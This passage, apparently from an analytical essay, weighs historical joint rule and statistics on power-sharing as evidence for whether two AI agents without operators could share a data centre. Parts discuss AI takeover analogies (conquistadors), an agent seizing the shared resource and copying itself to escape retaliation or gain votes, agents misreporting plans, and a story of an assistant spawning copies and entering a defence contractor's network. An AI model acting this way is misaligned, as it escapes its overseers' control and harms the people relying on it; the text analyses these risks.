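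The method allows for inland peoples being more warlike than coastal ones, and for British colonies being more peaceful than French ones. It fails if the combination of living inland and being under British rule affected war by some route other than inclusion. Traditional rulers, for example, could raise an army as well as bargain for a ministry. Wucherpfennig and Cederman (2022), in *Pre-Colonial and Colonial Origins of Inclusive Peace*, reply that the ability to raise an army would have made these groups more likely to fight, so the true benefit of inclusion would be larger than the estimate. That is a fair reply about armies, but traditional rulers may also have kept the peace in ways unrelated to the central government, which would make the estimate too high.

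Wucherpfennig and colleagues studied 167 ethnic groups in former British and French colonies and concluded that earlier research had understated how much inclusion reduces conflict.

McAlexander (2020) challenged the design's assumption about colonial rule. He compared British colonies with one another, measuring indirect rule by the share of court cases that went to customary courts. If ruling through traditional leaders helped remote groups enter government, the effect should have been stronger where there was more indirect rule. He found the reverse, and suggested that the two empires differed mainly in how they withdrew.

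Wucherpfennig and Cederman object that a colony-wide average does not show which groups the British ruled indirectly. The average also depends on geography, because colonies whose people lived further inland had more customary court cases (a correlation of 0.66 across fifteen colonies). They also cite Müller-Crepon, who traced lines of succession in 124 West African polities. After thirty years of colonial rule, a line was half as likely to have survived intact under France as under Britain. This suggests the empires differed long before they withdrew.

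They then repeated the test on 111 African groups, replacing distance from the coast with whether a group had its own state before colonisation. They used this measure because the British could rule through a people's existing king. A simple analysis showed almost no benefit from inclusion (coefficient −0.16, standard error 0.33). After correcting for selection, they got a coefficient of −1.36 (standard error 0.53). For a group that would otherwise have a 20 per cent chance of conflict, the simple estimate means a fall to about 16 per cent and the corrected one a fall to about 1 per cent.

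A fall from 20 per cent to 1 is suspiciously large. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the corrected estimate runs from nearly zero to about 12 per cent, so the data are consistent with a much smaller benefit. The correction relies on a link between British rule over a former state and inclusion, and that link is not statistically significant in the corrected model. Wucherpfennig and Cederman call the result preliminary. It is some evidence that inclusion helps, but the size of the benefit remains quite uncertain.

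Even a precise estimate would apply mainly to groups whose place in government depended on colonial practice. It might not hold for a group so powerful that any government would have had to include it.

### Modelling the choice to share

Another way to deal with selection is to model the government's decision whether to share power. *The Strategic Logic of Governmental Power Sharing and Civil War* (2022), a chapter in a book by Lars-Erik Cederman, Simon Hug and Julian Wucherpfennig, does this and concludes that simple analyses understate how much sharing power promotes peace. Wucherpfennig gives the details and figures in his article.

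His model resembles Fearon's, except that the government moves first. It either excludes a rival group or offers it a fixed share of power, and the group then accepts or fights. Suppose that all the power is worth 100, that the offered share is 40, and that war costs each side 20. A government that fights an excluded group also gains 10 by deterring other challengers. If everyone trusts the offer, the outcome depends on the group's chance of winning a war:

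| Group's chance of winning | Value of war to the group | Group's response | Government's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −10 | Never fights | Excludes |
| 25% | 5 | Fights if excluded | Excludes, and accepts war |
| 50% | 30 | Fights if excluded | Shares |
| 80% | 60 | Fights either way | Excludes |

With the 25 per cent group, the government expects 75 − 20 + 10 = 65 from war and 60 from sharing, so it prefers war. With the 50 per cent group, war is worth only 40 to the government, so it shares. The 80 per cent group would turn down a share of 40 because war is worth 60 to it.

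Now suppose the group expects the government to take back half of what it promises. The offer is then worth 20, and the group with an even chance of winning would rather fight for an expected 30. The government has no reason to share with a group that will fight anyway, so the two sides fail to make a deal that both would have liked. This is the commitment problem again, and it matters most when the group is strong.

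Wucherpfennig applied the model to a global dataset of 853 politically relevant ethnic groups from 1946 to 2017. A group counts as sharing power if its representatives have real influence in the central executive, whether or not the constitution provides for it. In Iraq from 2012 to 2017, for example, Shia Arabs and Kurds shared power while Sunni Arabs did not. A conflict counts if it killed at least 25 people in a year and involved a rebel organisation that recruited from the group and claimed to fight for it.

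The analysis covers 29,734 group-years (one group observed for one year), of which 10,644 were years of shared power. Conflicts began 221 times, or about once every 135 group-years. He measured a group's strength by its population relative to that of the groups in government, and the credibility of promises by how far institutions such as courts and legislatures constrained the executive.

His statistical method estimates the government's choice and the group's response together, to allow for factors missing from the data that may affect both. For example, a group with hidden weapons may be more likely to get an offer and also more likely to fight. Ignoring this would make sharing look more dangerous than it is.

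The results show that governments mostly shared power with groups that could threaten them. Where institutions were strong, larger groups were more likely to share power, and very large ones were almost certain to. Where institutions were weak, the chance of sharing rose with the group's strength until it was about equal to the government's, then fell. Both kinds of selection therefore occur, but on average sharing to placate threatening groups matters more. After correcting for selection, he found that sharing reduced conflict and that the simple method had understated the reduction by almost 20 per cent.

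That correction is small. If sharing really cut a group's yearly risk of conflict by half a percentage point, the simple method would show a cut of just over 0.4 points. The gap was larger for groups that had fought before. The main findings also held when he left out the former British and French colonies, so they do not depend on the cases in the 2016 study.

Leaving out failures can make sharing look better than it is. These studies include failures, and find that the remaining selection bias makes sharing look worse than it is. A list that leaves out failures can have both biases, and neither cancels the other. The correction for selection assumes that the model is roughly right and depends on particular assumptions about the statistical errors. It also uses population to measure both a group's strength and the share of power it would receive, because separate data are lacking.

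### Agreements that never took effect

Other researchers are much more critical of power-sharing. Rothchild and Roeder argued in 2005 that it gives politicians a reason to deepen ethnic divisions and usually fails to bring durable peace. Selway and Templeman (2012) found that the formal institutions associated with power-sharing made political violence worse. Among civil wars that have ended, Toft (2010) found that peace lasted longest after rebel victories, while Kreutz (2010) found that it lasted longest after government victories. Wucherpfennig reviews these studies alongside several that favour power-sharing, including Hartzell and Hoddie's finding that peace agreements with more power-sharing provisions last longer.

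Comparing settlements with victories raises the selection problem that he tries to solve. Parties usually negotiate when neither can win outright, so both can still fight afterwards, whereas a victory may leave only one side with an army. A shorter peace after a settlement could therefore be due to the balance of forces that led the parties to settle.

His stronger objection is that many of these studies measure rules on paper. Governments often fail to carry out formal agreements to share power, and some share power without any formal rule. He therefore measures who actually took part in government. This is the right way to find out whether sharing power keeps the peace while it operates, but it makes agreements look too promising to anyone deciding whether to sign one.

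Suppose that 100 groups sign agreements to share power. Forty of them actually get a share, and 4 of those return to war. The government never lets the other 60 in, and 30 of those return to war. The risk of war is 10 per cent among groups that shared power but 34 per cent among all 100 that signed. A dataset of actual practice records the 60 groups as excluded, so their 30 wars are counted under exclusion, although each followed a failed attempt to share power. Likewise, if a group's partners throw it out one year and it rebels the next, it would count as excluded when the fighting started.

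Some failures of shared rule are not counted. Because a conflict must kill at least 25 people to count, a bloodless coup that removes one of the partners is recorded as peace. The analysis also excludes groups that rule alone, because they have nobody to share with, including any that took over by pushing their partners out. Both omissions are reasonable in a study of civil war, but anyone arguing from the history of shared rule has to count these cases, because sharing has failed when one co-ruler takes everything, even without a fight.

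### When sharing enforces itself

Philip Roessler and David Ohls (2018) studied how rivals share power in weak states, where no court or legislature can hold a government to its promises. According to Wucherpfennig's summary, they argue that sharing can last if each side is strong enough to threaten the other. This may explain why sharing in weak states was most common between groups of about equal strength.

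On the earlier figures, a government that shares power keeps 60 and its partner gets 40. If the government throws out a partner with an even chance of winning the resulting war, it can expect 30 (50 − 20), or 40 if the war also deters other challengers, so the threat of war gives it a reason to keep its promise. The partner also does better with its share of 40 than with a war worth 30. But if the partner has only a 10 per cent chance of winning, it will not fight, and the government can take all 100. So neither side needs a guarantor as long as neither becomes much stronger than the other.

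This agrees with Villaró's view that the lords' equal strength protected the arrangement in Andorra. It also has the same weakness as rotation in the throne example. If holding office lets one side recruit officers or buy weapons, the balance that protects the agreement may not last.

Syria shows how hard it is to share power when the sides are unequal. The Alawites, who included the ruling family, were about 13 per cent of the population and the Sunnis about 65 per cent. Wucherpfennig argues that the regime could not safely share power with the Sunnis before the civil war, because nothing would have stopped them from taking all of it and punishing the Alawites. He thinks outside peacekeepers might have made a promise to share power credible. Walter (1997) had already found that peace settlements last longer when third parties guarantee them. These results suggest that a higher authority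 is most useful to unequal partners. There were too few historical lordships to compare equal and unequal partners in this way.

### How far organisations and cabinets resemble joint rule

Like co-rulers, the members of an international organisation are states with no common superior. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's definition requires at least three members, and nine of the eleven territories in the earlier table whose shared rule ended had only two rulers at a time. She also left out bodies that states meant to be temporary, including the Allied Control Councils after the Second World War. Four powers jointly governed occupied Germany through one of these councils, which was much closer to a condominium than a postal union is.

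Dijkstra and Debre include one joint occupation among their 21 dead major organisations, the commission through which the Allies supervised the Rhineland after the First World War. They attribute its end to its mandate expiring or being partly fulfilled. But most organisations own no territory, and an unhappy member can usually leave without giving up land. The death rate of organisations is therefore a doubtful guide to how often joint rule fails.

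Power-sharing governments resemble joint rule in a more important way, because the partners compete for control of a state and many could fight for it. Their record weakens one objection to the argument about AI agents, which is that rivals share only what neither badly wants. Governments have shared power over whole countries, often with the groups most able to threaten them, and this seems to have made war less likely.

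But a cabinet is easier to divide than a throne, because one group can run the army and another the treasury, and a larger group can have more ministries. The partners are also seldom equals at the start, since one of them already holds the government and decides whether to let the other in. These studies estimate the chance that a group goes to war in a given year, not how long the sharing lasts. A coalition that breaks up peacefully after eighteen months therefore adds to the evidence that sharing keeps the peace, though it would be a failure for two rulers who hoped to rule a territory jointly for fifty years.

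## Choosing which past cases count as comparable

About four in five international organisations lasted twenty years, compared with two in three of the condominia and similar arrangements. Anyone forecasting how a new shared arrangement will fare has to decide which of these figures applies, if either does. Even perfect statistics on every class of past cases would not settle which class to use.

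### One case in several classes

The logician John Venn described this problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but benefits nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, so the first figure is a reason for him to stay away and the second is a reason to go.

Both statistics can be true, but they aren't enough to answer the question. Say there are 1,000 Englishmen and 1,000 people with consumption, with 100 people in both groups. Those 100 could be the tenth of Englishmen whom Madeira benefits, or they could be the tenth of consumptives whom it harms. In symbols, P(benefit | Englishman) = 0.1 and P(benefit | consumptive) = 0.9 are compatible with any value of P(benefit | consumptive Englishman) from 0 to 1.

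The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), called this the problem of the reference class. He advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. For Smith that means consumptive Englishmen, if enough of them have been studied. Reichenbach recognised that we may have good statistics on each of two classes but none on their overlap, and that probability theory can't supply the missing statistics.

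Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that treating a probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency doesn't avoid the problem, because the main rival accounts of probability face a version of it too. He suggests treating conditional probabilities as the basic ones. Smith's chance of benefiting is then 10 per cent given that he is English and 90 per cent given that he is consumptive, and he need not have an unconditional chance as well. This removes the apparent contradiction, but Smith still has to choose which probability to use when deciding whether to buy a ticket.

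An insurer with thousands of customers can check whether its forecasts are right on average among Englishmen and also among consumptives, and adjust them until they are right for both groups. Roth and Tolbert, in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), argue that statistical tools can reduce the problem in this way when someone makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single individual like Smith. Two parties considering one agreement are in Smith's position because they need a forecast for a single case.

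### When the narrowest class has two members

Reichenbach's advice to use a narrow class works for life insurance because a narrow class of people can still be large, but a narrow class of shared territories contains very few cases. Four of the twelve modern arrangements (the eleven that ended plus Pheasant Island) lasted at least fifty years. If the new case concerns something small and valuable with no higher authority over its owners, the only two matches are Moresnet, which lasted about a century, and Trieste, which lasted seven years.

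The success rate in this class is 50 per cent, but with only two cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1 to 99 per cent. The interval for all twelve cases is also wide, from about 10 to 65 per cent. Narrowing the class again makes the estimate even less reliable, because only one case is left. The success rate is 100 per cent if the new case resembles a mine, which leaves Moresnet, and zero if it resembles a port, which leaves Trieste.

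Statisticians often compromise by including the less similar cases but giving them less weight than the closest ones. Of the ten other arrangements, three lasted fifty years. If each of the ten counts as half a case, they contribute 1.5 successes out of 5, and adding Moresnet and Trieste at full weight makes 2.5 out of 7, or 36 per cent. This is more sensible than relying on two cases. But weighting doesn't solve the reference class problem, because choosing the weights still requires judging how much Sudan or Samoa resembles the new case.

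### Two AI agents and a data centre

Suppose two future AI agents, with no operator able to overrule them, agree to hold a data centre jointly. How likely are they to still be sharing it twenty years later? Twenty years is a long time in computing, but for several classes of historical cases there is a figure for how often sharing lasted that long.

| Class of past cases | Outcome after twenty years | Share |
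|---|---|---|
| The twelve modern arrangements | Still shared | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| The seven of these that meet a strict definition of condominium | Still shared | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| International organisations | Still in existence | About 80% |
| Ethnic groups in studies of power-sharing | No armed conflict begun | About 86% |
| Four famous pairs of Roman emperors | Still ruling together | 0 of 4 |

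Shared rule of Sakhalin lasted exactly twenty years. If it had ended a little sooner, the first two figures would fall to 58 and 71 per cent.

The power-sharing figure is based on a finding that a conflict began about once in every 135 group-years. If that rate were constant, 86 per cent of groups would go twenty years without a conflict. The figure covers groups both inside and outside government, so it is not a true base rate for power-sharing pacts. Calculating one would require tracking every pact from its signing until the sharing stopped.

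The four pairs of co-emperors are Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus, who ruled together for eight years until Verus died; Caracalla and Geta, who ruled together for less than a year before Caracalla had his brother killed; Diocletian and Maximian, who abdicated together after nineteen years; and Constantine and Licinius, whose eleven years together ended in a war that Constantine won. Because these pairs are famous, the fact that none of their arrangements lasted shouldn't be treated as a base rate. A proper count would include every Roman emperor who took a colleague, and whoever does the count would have to decide whether a father who promoted his young son was sharing power. Human lifespans also limit how long any two people can rule together.

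The agents' chance of still sharing after twenty years therefore ranges from zero to 86 per cent, depending on the class. It also depends on what counts as success. If success means only that neither partner attacks the other over what they share, eleven of the twelve modern arrangements succeeded, and so did two of the four pairs of emperors.

Averaging the rows doesn't help much. The average of all five is 64 per cent, and leaving out the emperors raises it to 80. The condominia also count twice, only because there are two definitions of them. Splitting a favourable class into several rows can raise the average without any new evidence.

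The data centre might belong in a narrower class, with the dams that two states own together. Partners can meter computing time, as Brazil and Paraguay meter the electricity from Itaipu, and a data centre has no residents. Samuels thinks water is easier to share than most land because states generally want only the water's resources. One of his examples is the streams along the Prussian-Dutch border, which the two states put under joint ownership in 1816. A German miller later tried to register a right to draw water from one of them, and a German court held that neither state could make law for the streams on its own.

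But an agent with sole control of a data centre might use the computing power to become much stronger than its partner. In that respect the data centre is more like a throne or a fortress, which rivals have fought over. It can therefore be classed with either dams or thrones, just as Smith can be classed with either English people or consumptives.

### Do condominia form a class at all?

Some lawyers doubt that even the condominia are comparable with one another. In his entry on condominium in the *Encyclopedia of Public International Law* (1992), Schneider held that nobody can derive general rules from them because "the special character of each individual case prevents any such attempt". Samuels quotes this passage at the start of his article but goes on to draw lessons from a series of condominia.

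Schneider and Samuels disagree less than it appears, because they ask different questions. Schneider asked whether the individual cases add up to a body of international law, with settled rules that would apply to the next condominium. Samuels asks what makes a condominium work. Condominia may have no shared body of law and still tend to fail for similar reasons, much as marriages do in countries with different divorce laws.

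Schneider's point that each case is special does not rule out forecasting. Every patient is special too, and insurers still set premiums. The differences between cases matter only if they affect the outcome. Schneider himself generalised when he wrote that condominium had never become more than an emergency measure, a temporary solution or a last resort. He cited the condominia set up after the First World War as evidence.

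Samuels replies in a footnote that the entities created after that war were not condominia. Much of his article distinguishes condominia from similar arrangements, including the coimperium, in which states jointly exercise authority over somebody else's territory, as the Allies did in Germany after 1945. This is a real legal distinction, and a historian could apply it by reading the founding documents. But Samuels also argues that some condominia, such as Sudan, failed because their rulers treated them as a coimperium, acting as caretakers with no long-term plans. Classifying cases this way would depend on how the rulers behaved, and poor joint government is part of what failure means. If we excluded cases on that ground, we could exclude almost any failed condominium.

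The share of the twelve modern arrangements that lasted fifty years depends heavily on which cases are counted. A defender of shared rule could remove the five whose founding documents did not create joint sovereignty, and Schleswig-Holstein because it was only a placeholder. Four of the remaining six lasted fifty years, or 67 per cent. A critic could keep the cases the defender removed and instead exclude Sudan, because Britain ran it alone, and Moresnet, because neither ruler gave up its original claim. Then two of ten lasted fifty years, or 20 per cent. There is a respectable argument for each exclusion, and the historical facts are the same in both counts.

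As with negative cases, the safeguard is to fix the rules of membership before looking at outcomes. A researcher could write down the definition, give the founding treaties to someone who doesn't know how the arrangements ended, and let that person decide which ones qualify. The researcher could also publish each excluded case with the rule that excluded it, so that readers can see whether the rule removed more failures than successes. Blinding is difficult with famous cases, since a lawyer who reads that Austria and Prussia divided an administration in 1865 may well remember that they went to war in 1866. It would work better with the obscure shared lordships of the Holy Roman Empire.

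### Judging an analogy by its causes

Another approach is to argue from analogy, by asking why a particular arrangement lasted and whether the same cause would operate in the new case, instead of looking for the right class of cases.

The philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments in a table with two columns, one for the known case and one for the new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* illustrates this with the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid's argument that there may be life on Mars. Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, have at least one moon, turn on an axis and are subject to gravity. Earth supports life, so perhaps Mars does too. Hesse called the similarities between the columns horizontal relations. Vertical relations hold within a column, such as any causal link between Earth having a moon and supporting life.

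The encyclopedia rejects a simple rule of counting similarities, though John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion somewhat more probable. Its counterexample comes from Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical structure as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour are often found in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to gather in groups as well.

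Hesse therefore required a causal link between the known similarities and the one we want to infer. Paul Bartha's dissertation, *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences*, starts from this principle and from her further condition that there be "no compelling reasons" to deny that the same kind of link holds in the new case. According to *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, Bartha later complained that her theory still relied too much on horizontal relations. In his model, the person making the argument explains how the outcome came about in the known case, then checks each important factor against the new case. The argument can fail if one of these factors is missing, but differences that played no part in the outcome don't matter.

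Here is the data centre beside the Itaipu dam:

| Itaipu dam | Data centre held by two AI agents | Likely to affect whether sharing lasts? |
|---|---|---|
| Partners can meter and split the electricity | Partners can meter and split the computing time | Yes, in favour |
| Nobody lives in it | Nobody lives in it | Yes, in favour |
| Seizing it would not let either state overpower the other | Seizing it might let one agent overpower the other | Yes, against |
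| Handles a great deal of electricity | Handles a great deal of electricity | No |
| Still shared, more than fifty years after the treaty | Unknown | |

The first row depends on evidence that metering helps sharing last, and the dam alone can't provide it. The Saudi–Kuwaiti zone offers some, since the sharing of its oil outlasted the joint government. Abyei also has oil, but this has not brought peace, so a measurable output is not enough. Judging an analogy by its causes avoids choosing a class of cases arbitrarily, but it still requires cases where sharing stopped.

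The approach also helps us choose a class of comparable cases. Once we know which features affect how long sharing lasts, we have a reason to sort past cases by them and to ignore those that don't.

The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each analogy depends on particular facts about the case. This is close to Schneider's remark about special character, but Norton takes it as a reason to investigate the case rather than give up on the inference.

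How much an analogy has to prove depends on its conclusion. The encyclopedia distinguishes between showing that an idea deserves to be taken seriously and that it is probable to some degree. L. Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument suggestive because it concluded only that there may be life on Mars, while Mill seems to have rejected it because we knew so little about the planet. An analogy with Itaipu can likewise show that joint control of a data centre is worth considering, but it gives little evidence of how likely that is to work. Easwaran's review of Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* notes that people typically turn to analogy in fields they don't yet understand well enough for stronger arguments, and the study of AI agents without operators is certainly one of those fields.

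Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* also separates analogies used to predict from analogies used to supply concepts. "Condominium" may be a useful word for a jointly held data centre even if the history of condominia can't be used to predict how well that arrangement will work.

### Historical cases in arguments about AI

Writers on AI have had the same difficulties with other historical questions. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas asks whether states and companies could hold back from developing dangerous AI. He lists technologies that somebody delayed or abandoned, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet plan for a national computer network, to counter the common assumption that nobody ever gives up a powerful technology. Maas has described the full list as about 160 candidate cases, many of which need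 further study.

Failed condominia tend to drop out of the record, which makes shared rule look more successful than it was. The record of technological restraint has the opposite bias. People remember the weapons that appeared and the treaties that failed to stop them, but mostly forget the weapons that nobody built, so the record probably understates how often restraint has worked.

It is also hard to decide which cases belong in this set. Maas includes the electric car, which had as large a market share as the petrol car in the United States in the 1900s. He attributes its decline to the petrol engine's more masculine image and its appeal for touring. But petrol cars also went further, and if that was the main reason, buyers chose the better product. Maas admits that motives are hard to establish. He also warns against the opposite error of assuming that any weapon a state gave up could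 never have worked.

A list of restraint cases can't give a base rate, because it doesn't show how many cases there were in total. Nuclear weapons are the exception, since that total can be estimated. Maas counts between 31 and 38 programmes that states undertook or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. Ten states are known or generally believed to have built a bomb, so about 70 per cent of the programmes did not produce one. But the United States pressed some of the other states to stop, including South Korea and Taiwan, so that restraint may have depended on a stronger power. The same may be true of some of the old shared lordships.

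Maas asks what made restraint possible in the past, rather than simply applying the historical rate to AI, and finds several of the causes weak or absent for AI. Some abandoned technologies had a long, uncertain path to completion with nothing profitable along the way, were controlled by a single institution, or faced a hostile public. Hesse and Bartha recommend this kind of check, and it makes his conclusion more cautious than the length of his list might suggest.

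Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, has used the conquistadors to answer a different claim, that an AI system could take over the world only if it were stronger than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred Spaniards each and many local allies, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Three cases are enough to show that a small force has sometimes conquered a much larger one, but not how often such attempts succeed.

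That would require including the expeditions that failed. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and four are known to have survived. Kokotajlo could fairly reply that he was counting attacks on empires, and that Florida had no empire to capture. This may be right, but excluding Narváez is another decision about which cases count that raises the success rate.

The main objection to Kokotajlo's argument was that smallpox and other diseases had devastated the Americas, and if they explain the Spanish victories, the cases are weak evidence about technology or cunning. He answered that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that even a large loss of population would leave the conquerors heavily outnumbered. In *Predictions Questions About Conquistadors*, he then wrote down what he expected further reading to show and how confident he was in each prediction, a practice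 that historians of shared rule could copy. He gave only 20 per cent to his full ranking of Cortés's technologies, with steel armour first and guns last. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reports that after reading some history books he knew much more but had not changed his overall opinion. Although he judged the results himself, readers could see what he had predicted.

Kokotajlo has since objected to the phrase "outside view", which originally meant forecasting from the record of similar past cases rather than from the details of the case at hand. There is evidence that this method improves forecasts. But people had started to use the phrase for trend lines, deference to experts and even the feeling that an idea sounds too strange to be true, and he thought the shared name gave these more credibility than they deserved. He recommended dropping the phrase and naming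 the specific method instead.

Some replies defended the phrase, arguing that most people pay too little attention to past cases and would otherwise rely on intuitions that are often worse. Another reply predicted that people would go on choosing whichever class suited them and just call it a reference class. It proposed that if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from each other, the argument should be treated as an analogy and not given the authority of a base rate. A third pointed out that analogies and base rates differ only in degree, since even a forecast of next year from the last ten years assumes that next year will be similar.

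The test is still useful for the data centre. The past cases of joint sovereignty vary enormously. Sudan, for example, was more than 300 million times the size of Pheasant Island. But human governments ruled all of them, whereas the data centre would have no human rulers. The percentages in the table are base rates for AI agents only if that difference doesn't affect whether sharing lasts.

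## Differences between AI agents and human rulers that affect the inference

The base rates for the data centre apply only if premise 3 holds, meaning that AI agents resemble past rulers in the respects that matter for sharing. AI agents have no bodies, heirs or religion, but a difference weakens the inference only if it changes something that made shared rule last or fail.

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) set out the assumptions under which researchers may apply a finding from one population to another. They remark that researchers usually prefer to list the threats to doing this, because listing threats looks prudent and stating assumptions invites criticism.

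### Reweighting the past

Suppose researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to predict what the same treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, the researchers can take the Los Angeles result for each age group and weight it by New York's mix of ages. In symbols, this transport formula is

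P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × P\*(*z*).

Here *x* is the treatment, *y* is the outcome, and *z* is the condition that differs between the populations (age). The star marks the target population, and "do" means somebody imposes the treatment, as in an experiment.

Suppose that shared rule lasts in 80 per cent of cases when the stakes are low and 20 per cent when they are high. If 90 per cent of the historical cases had low stakes, the record shows a success rate of 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 per cent. If only 10 per cent of cases involving AI agents have low stakes, their expected success rate is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 26 per cent. The historical rate, though correct for the past, is nearly three times the rate to expect for AI agents.

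The "do" in the formula requires the 80 and 20 per cent to be the success rates that would result if somebody made the parties share. Real rulers chose to share, so selection into sharing could bias both figures before any reweighting.

Researchers can ignore some differences. Suppose New Yorkers and Angelenos differ in their language skills, which have no effect on the treatment or the outcome. If New Yorkers learn these skills younger, and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment. But if their skills differ because New Yorkers are older, researchers have to adjust the result for age, because age affects the outcome. They can't tell from the language scores alone which explanation is right.

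Human rulers have bodies, and AI agents typically do not. This difference may matter because rulers die, as Lucius Verus did, ending his joint rule with Marcus Aurelius. Having a body does not in itself explain why any treaty lasted.

### What reweighting cannot fix

The formula can only reweight conditions that appear in the historical record, and no past ruler could be copied. If *z* is whether the parties can copy themselves, the formula gives full weight to rulers who could, of whom there were none, and zero weight to every real condominium. The success rate for AI agents could then be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and finding more historical cases would not narrow that range.

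This is fatal only if copying affects whether sharing lasts. If it doesn't, researchers can ignore it, like the language skills.

Even a condition found in the historical record may affect AI agents differently. Khosrowi (2019) warns in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that reweighting corrects only for differences in how common a condition is. High stakes might, for example, reduce success less among AI agents than among princes. If they cut the agents' success rate from 80 per cent to 60 rather than to 20, the target population in the earlier example would have a success rate of 62 per cent, not 26.

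A condition can even have opposite effects in two places. In Khosrowi's example, extra teaching helps pupils in one school system by letting them review the material. In another, it lowers pupils' marks because classmates look down on those who need it, which makes them lose confidence. Reweighting by the amount of extra teaching would push the prediction in the wrong direction.

Pearl and Bareinboim handle these possibilities with a causal diagram in which the researcher marks each mechanism that may differ between the two populations. The researcher assumes that the unmarked mechanisms are the same in both. A researcher who marks every mechanism out of caution cannot apply any findings from one population to the other.

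### The extrapolator's circle

Someone has to study the target to find out which mechanisms to mark, but people extrapolate because they can't study the target fully. To show that the target is similar enough, they may need to know already how it behaves, and then they have no need to extrapolate. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*.

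Suppose fear of retaliation made Prussia and the Netherlands keep their agreement on Moresnet. To show that the same fear would make two AI agents with no operator keep an agreement, we might have to watch such agents share something valuable for years. By then we would know whether they could share it, so we would no longer need Moresnet as evidence.

One response is to assume that findings carry over unless there is a known reason to doubt it, but this rule lets us extrapolate most freely where we know least. As Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, the less we know about a target, the fewer reasons for doubt we have. The rule would therefore allow extrapolation to hypothetical AI agents without operators largely because we know so little about them.

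Steel's own solution is to compare only the stages of a process where the two populations are likely to differ in ways that matter. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons from mould that cause liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which itself causes liver cancer. Researchers could not ethically dose people to find out, so they compared how the three species break the poisons down. The first phase is similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxify the poisons very effectively, while rats and humans do not. The researchers could therefore establish that rats were the better guide to humans without tracing every step from exposure to tumour in people.

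Khosrowi doubts that this method helps much when nobody in the target population has experienced the cause yet. His example is bed nets, which protect against malarial mosquitoes only if people hang them over their beds. Some people use them for fishing instead. In a region where nobody has handed out nets, no statistics can show what people there would do with them. Similarly, no statistics can show how AI agents with no operator would behave if they shared control, because none have done so yet.

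Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process separately, such as whether the insecticide on the nets kills the local mosquitoes, and asking people how they would use a net. Researchers can likewise test whether current AI agents hand over a resource when their turn ends. Asking the agents what they would do is less promising, because, as Khosrowi notes, people may misreport their plans if they gain by it, and an agent that would seize control has a reason to promise that it wouldn't.

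The earlier cases of shared rule suggest comparing AI agents with human rulers on four requirements. Each ruler had to know who the other party was, believe its promises, stay safe while the other held power, and be able to punish a breach. The table lists the traits of AI agents that could change one of these requirements.

| Trait of AI agents | Historical mechanism it affects | Likely effect on sharing |
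|---|---|---|
| Copying and merging | Rulers knew whom to punish for a breach | Mostly hinders |
| Readable code | Rulers had to trust promises they could not check | Helps, if reading the code reveals what the agent will do |
| Speed | A ruler needed time to grow stronger in office | Unclear |
| No natural lifespan | Deaths and successions disrupted agreements | Unclear |
| Dependence on hardware | A ruler out of office could still look after himself | Hinders if the partner controls the hardware, helps if an outsider does |
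| Dependence on operators | A higher authority could punish a breach | Helps while the operator stays in control |

### Who are the parties?

It was clear how many lords Maastricht had, but it can be hard to tell how many AI agents there are. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's *How to Count AIs* begins with a story set in 2030, in which a householder accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and passes some of the work to a group of small, cheap models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody can establish which AI system made the decision, or even how many AI agents took part.

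The article is about legal liability, but a co-ruler would face the same difficulties. Seventeen copies might be one agent or seventeen. Systems built by rival companies might work together so closely that they amount to one agent. An agent may exist for only a few minutes, or for years while its developers replace every part of it. If someone copies an agent, it is unclear which of the two is the original.

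Arbel and his co-authors propose counting a group of AI systems as one agent if it pursues a coherent set of goals. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whichever of them misbehaves. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty, so the law has to treat the twins as two agents to deter them. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to everything while Betty keeps misbehaving, and the law has to treat them as one agent.

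The threat of retaliation that restrained human co-rulers could fail against an AI agent that runs as several copies. Suppose one copy seizes the shared data centre and passes its contents to copies elsewhere, and the partner responds by shutting down that copy. If the other copies have the same goals, the agent has lost very little. If each copy instead cares about achieving its goals itself, the threat of shutdown would deter it. But a partner might not know which kind of agent it faces, because two systems can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

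Copying also makes it risky to share control by headcount. If two agents have one vote each and one makes nine copies of itself, it and its copies hold ten of the eleven votes. Past rulers avoided a similar problem by giving rights to each side rather than to each person on it. Maastricht's charter set out the rights of each lord, and neither could gain a larger share by having more children.

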